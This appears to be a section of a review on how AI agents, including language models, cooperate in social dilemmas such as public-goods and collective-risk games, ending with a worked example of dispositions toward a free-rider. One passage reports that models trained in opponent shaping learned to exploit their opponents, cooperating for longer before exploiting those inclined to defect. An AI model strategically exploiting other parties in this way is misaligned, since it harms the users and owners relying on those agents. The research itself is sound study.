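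It isn't clear that reciprocity was responsible. With more than two players, the formula multiplies the agent's own past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current ones. The past advantages are kept as one running total, not one per player, so losses caused by an exploiter make training favour harming cooperators as well. Recordings show that the trained agents kept more apple bushes alive, but restraint could explain this as easily as retaliation.

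Advantage Alignment has since worked with as many as ten agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulation in which companies can spend money on reducing a shared climate risk. Agents trained on the group's total reward failed to find the best outcome in groups of more than four, while Advantage Alignment kept finding it. But the companies were all copies of one agent, as were the investors, so the groups contained no committed free-rider. The researchers attribute part of the success to a bias early in training that favours joint gains whatever the others have done, which is closer to unconditional cooperation.

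With language models, most of this work still involves two players. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced ones. Training with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, raised joint payoffs and protected the models against greedy partners. But in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), models trained to influence their opponents exploited them in all three games tested. When opponents were initially inclined to defect, the models cooperated for longer before exploiting them.

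*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) considers only two players because a defection then has only one possible source, so the agent can punish the player responsible. The agent learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one, and switches to the hostile one for a while when its partner's actions are worth less to the agent than it expected. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, an agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 against an ordinary learner, which earned 3.7. The switching agent taught the same kind of learner to cooperate almost all the time.

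### Models that contribute a fair share by default

Many language models cooperate without any of this training. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games to test whether such cooperation responds to the situation. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p.

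A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everyone contributes this share, the group meets the target and each player keeps 20, whereas if nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when the risk, p, is above 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk at all and the money was simply lost. These results are for groups of identical copies, averaged over all risk levels except in the second column:

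| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Groups that met the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Grok's groups always succeeded, but they paid so much that little was left to protect.

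Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed about the same at low and high risk, even though they mostly answered correctly when asked in separate calls which strategy paid more at each level. Misjudging the payoffs therefore doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Telling the models that only their own final cash mattered cut contributions at zero risk to below 5 units for every model except Grok. Even then, only GPT moved from a small contribution at low risk (7.7) to a fair share at high risk (20.1).

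#### Fixed partners and a missing last payment

The models weren't strictly unconditional cooperators either. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners that followed a fixed rule. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained most of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. But no model consistently found the most profitable response.

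Games with partners who never contribute are the clearest test, because one player can't reach the 120-unit target alone. Claude, GPT and Gemini each contributed between 8 and 14 units, almost all while the target was still reachable. They weren't told their partners were scripted, so early contributions may have been a reasonable gamble. Qwen and Grok each contributed about 30 units, more than a third of them after failure was certain.

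In mixed groups, one agent's late shortfall could make the whole group miss its target. Groups of only Gemini agents never missed it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing all remaining units, skipping that last contribution saves the agent 2 units but cuts its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, and everyone else's from 20 to 2. Reciprocity can't prevent this because there is no later round in which to respond. Groups of Claude or Grok agents coped better because they had contributed more than the minimum.

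#### Which model spreads

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when agents tend to switch to models that earn more. In a population of six agents, all playing in one group, Qwen spread most. Members of a group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes least always ends up ahead of the others, even if the group fails. At a risk of 90%, groups in this population met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model had been picked at random.

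When a population of 30 agents formed random groups of six, members of failed groups could now copy agents that did well in successful ones. Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk, while Qwen still spread most at low risk.

Willis and colleagues found that copying favoured selfishness in larger groups. Huynh and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they enlarged the population but kept the groups at six. Their result also changed when agents responded only weakly to payoffs or when the researchers removed one of the models.

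### A few fixed cooperators among ten agents

Agents that always contribute might keep conditional cooperators contributing too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this in a public goods game with ten agents and a multiplier of 3. Each group contained zero, one or two programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and carried their wealth over from round to round.

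Without fixed cooperators, the agents began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and in the researchers' statistical model this share then fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one fixed cooperator nearly eliminated the decline, and adding two produced a slight rise. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as adding one fixed cooperator.

The agents also took some advantage of the fixed cooperators. Each agent predicted what the others would give. Relative to these predictions, agents contributed about 4 percentage points less in groups with two fixed cooperators than in groups with none.

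To test whether the effect lasted, Hu and colleagues had every agent play one more round with nine strangers and no fixed cooperators. Agents from groups with fixed cooperators did not contribute more than the others by a statistically significant margin. The exception was GPT-4.1, which contributed more if it had come from a group with two fixed cooperators where contributions were public.

The effect lasted ten rounds with the fixed cooperators present, but there is little sign that it survived without them. The test was a hard one, however, because it removed the old group, most of the agent's memory and any future rounds. Each of these changes would give a conditional cooperator a reason to contribute less. The test also doesn't show what would happen if the fixed cooperators left a group that kept playing.

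The share of fixed cooperators a group needs may depend on how they can influence the other agents. *You Only Align Once* (2026) placed agents trained to cooperate among unmodified ones. About 20% were enough when agents could address the whole team, but it took 50% in a simulation where agents traded in pairs. The assistants in the running example can't address one another, so they can influence each other only through how well the service works.

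### Four responses to one free-rider

A worked example shows who loses earnings under each disposition, and how much. Ten players each receive 10 units a round for ten rounds, and the multiplier is 2. One player never contributes. Eight contribute 10 in the first round and then match the other nine players' average contribution from the previous round. The last player is an AI agent whose owner receives its earnings, and it also contributes 10 in the first round.

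The agent can then withdraw for good, match the average like the others, or keep contributing. It can also keep contributing and spend 3 units a round on fines that take 9 from the free-rider, slightly more than the 8 gained by not contributing. Suppose the free-rider never changes. The totals over ten rounds are:

| The agent's disposition | Owner | Each of the eight others | Free-rider | Whole group |
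|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | 165 | 130 | 175 | 1,377 |
| Match the average | 150 | 150 | 212 | 1,561 |
| Always contribute | 133 | 162 | 233 | 1,665 |
| Always contribute and fine | 103 | 162 | 143 | 1,545 |

Each player would earn 200 units under full cooperation and 100 if nobody contributed. Withdrawing earns the owner 32 units more than always contributing would, but it reduces the free-rider's earnings by 58 and the eight others' combined earnings by 263.

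The others lose so much because they respond to the agent's withdrawal by contributing less themselves. By the tenth round they contribute 1.2 units each if the agent withdraws, 3.5 if it matches the average and 5.5 if it always contributes. One unconditional contributor exactly offsets one free-rider here, so the others' contributions never fall below 5 however long the game lasts. The fixed cooperators in Hu and colleagues' experiment may have worked in a similar way.

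The ranking changes if one developer supplies all nine cooperating agents and gives them the same disposition:

| Disposition of all nine agents | Each of the nine owners | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | 108 | 118 |
| Match the average | 150 | 212 |
| Always contribute | 180 | 280 |
| Always contribute and share the cost of fines | 177 | 190 |

Withdrawing was the best choice for one owner while the others kept contributing for a time, but it is the worst choice when every owner withdraws. A developer who tests a single agent among other people's agents could therefore pick a disposition that does badly once many agents share it.

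#### If the free-rider can learn

An adaptive free-rider would compare its earnings with the 200 units it could have earned by contributing throughout. In both tables, withdrawal leaves it with less than that. In the first, a single agent's withdrawal is enough, because the eight others spread it through the group. This cascade makes the threat of withdrawal effective, but it also hurts the cooperators.

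Always contributing never deters a free-rider, and matching the average doesn't deter one within ten rounds. In the second table, though, free-riding would stop being advantageous in a game of 13 or more rounds.

Fines become much more attractive to the owner if they work quickly. If the free-rider in the first table starts contributing after two rounds, the fines stop and the owner ends with 176 units, more than any other disposition in that table earns. If the free-rider starts contributing within five rounds, the owner still ends with more than by always contributing without fines.

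### The arguments for each disposition

The case for unconditional cooperation is strongest when free-riders are few and don't respond to what others do. One free-rider among ten lowers each contributor's payoff by 2 units a round, and with the same multiplier, one among 100 lowers it by only 0.2. Accepting this small loss avoids a collapse in cooperation that could lower every member's payoff by 10 units a round. Unconditional cooperation also keeps an accidental failure to contribute from setting off retaliation.

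Restraint can also work well when exploitation isn't the main problem. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, Morri and colleagues found somewhat higher total rewards with an agent that always cooperated (18) than with one that switched to hostility (16), though the results varied a lot between runs. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations of simple programmed agents, all-altruist populations did best where the resource was scarce, while mixed populations did better where it was plentiful.

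The main objection to an agent that always contributes is that its owner bears the losses. In the group of ten, once more than five players free-ride, a contributor earns less than it would if nobody contributed. A lone contributor among nine free-riders ends ten rounds with 20 units, compared with 92 for an agent that stops contributing after the first round. Other players may also learn to rely on a dependable contributor. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only about half its fair share when grouped with five copies of the generous Grok, and the models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* had learned to exploit whoever they played.

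Conditional cooperation is most justified where there may be many free-riders or where free-riders can learn. It limits what the agent's owner can lose, and free-riders may contribute from the start if they expect the agent to stop cooperating when they don't. But accidents can also make the agent stop cooperating, and when the threat doesn't deter free-riders, the other cooperators bear most of the loss.

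An agent can keep contributing and penalise the free-rider separately, which deters free-riding without hurting the other cooperators. The weakness is second-order free-riding, where others benefit from the penalties without helping to pay for them. In the first table, one owner paid 30 units for fines and the others paid nothing. An enforceable contract or set of service rules could spread this cost among the owners.

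A developer who can't count on penalties could still limit unconditional cooperation. For example, the agent could contribute fully as long as the group gave at least half of the possible total in the previous round. In the first table, this agent would never withdraw and would earn 133 units, the same as an agent that always contributes. Among nine free-riders, it would withdraw after one round and end with 92. If every agent except the free-riders used this rule, contributions would continue with up to five free-riders out of ten, but a sixth would end all contributions in the next round.
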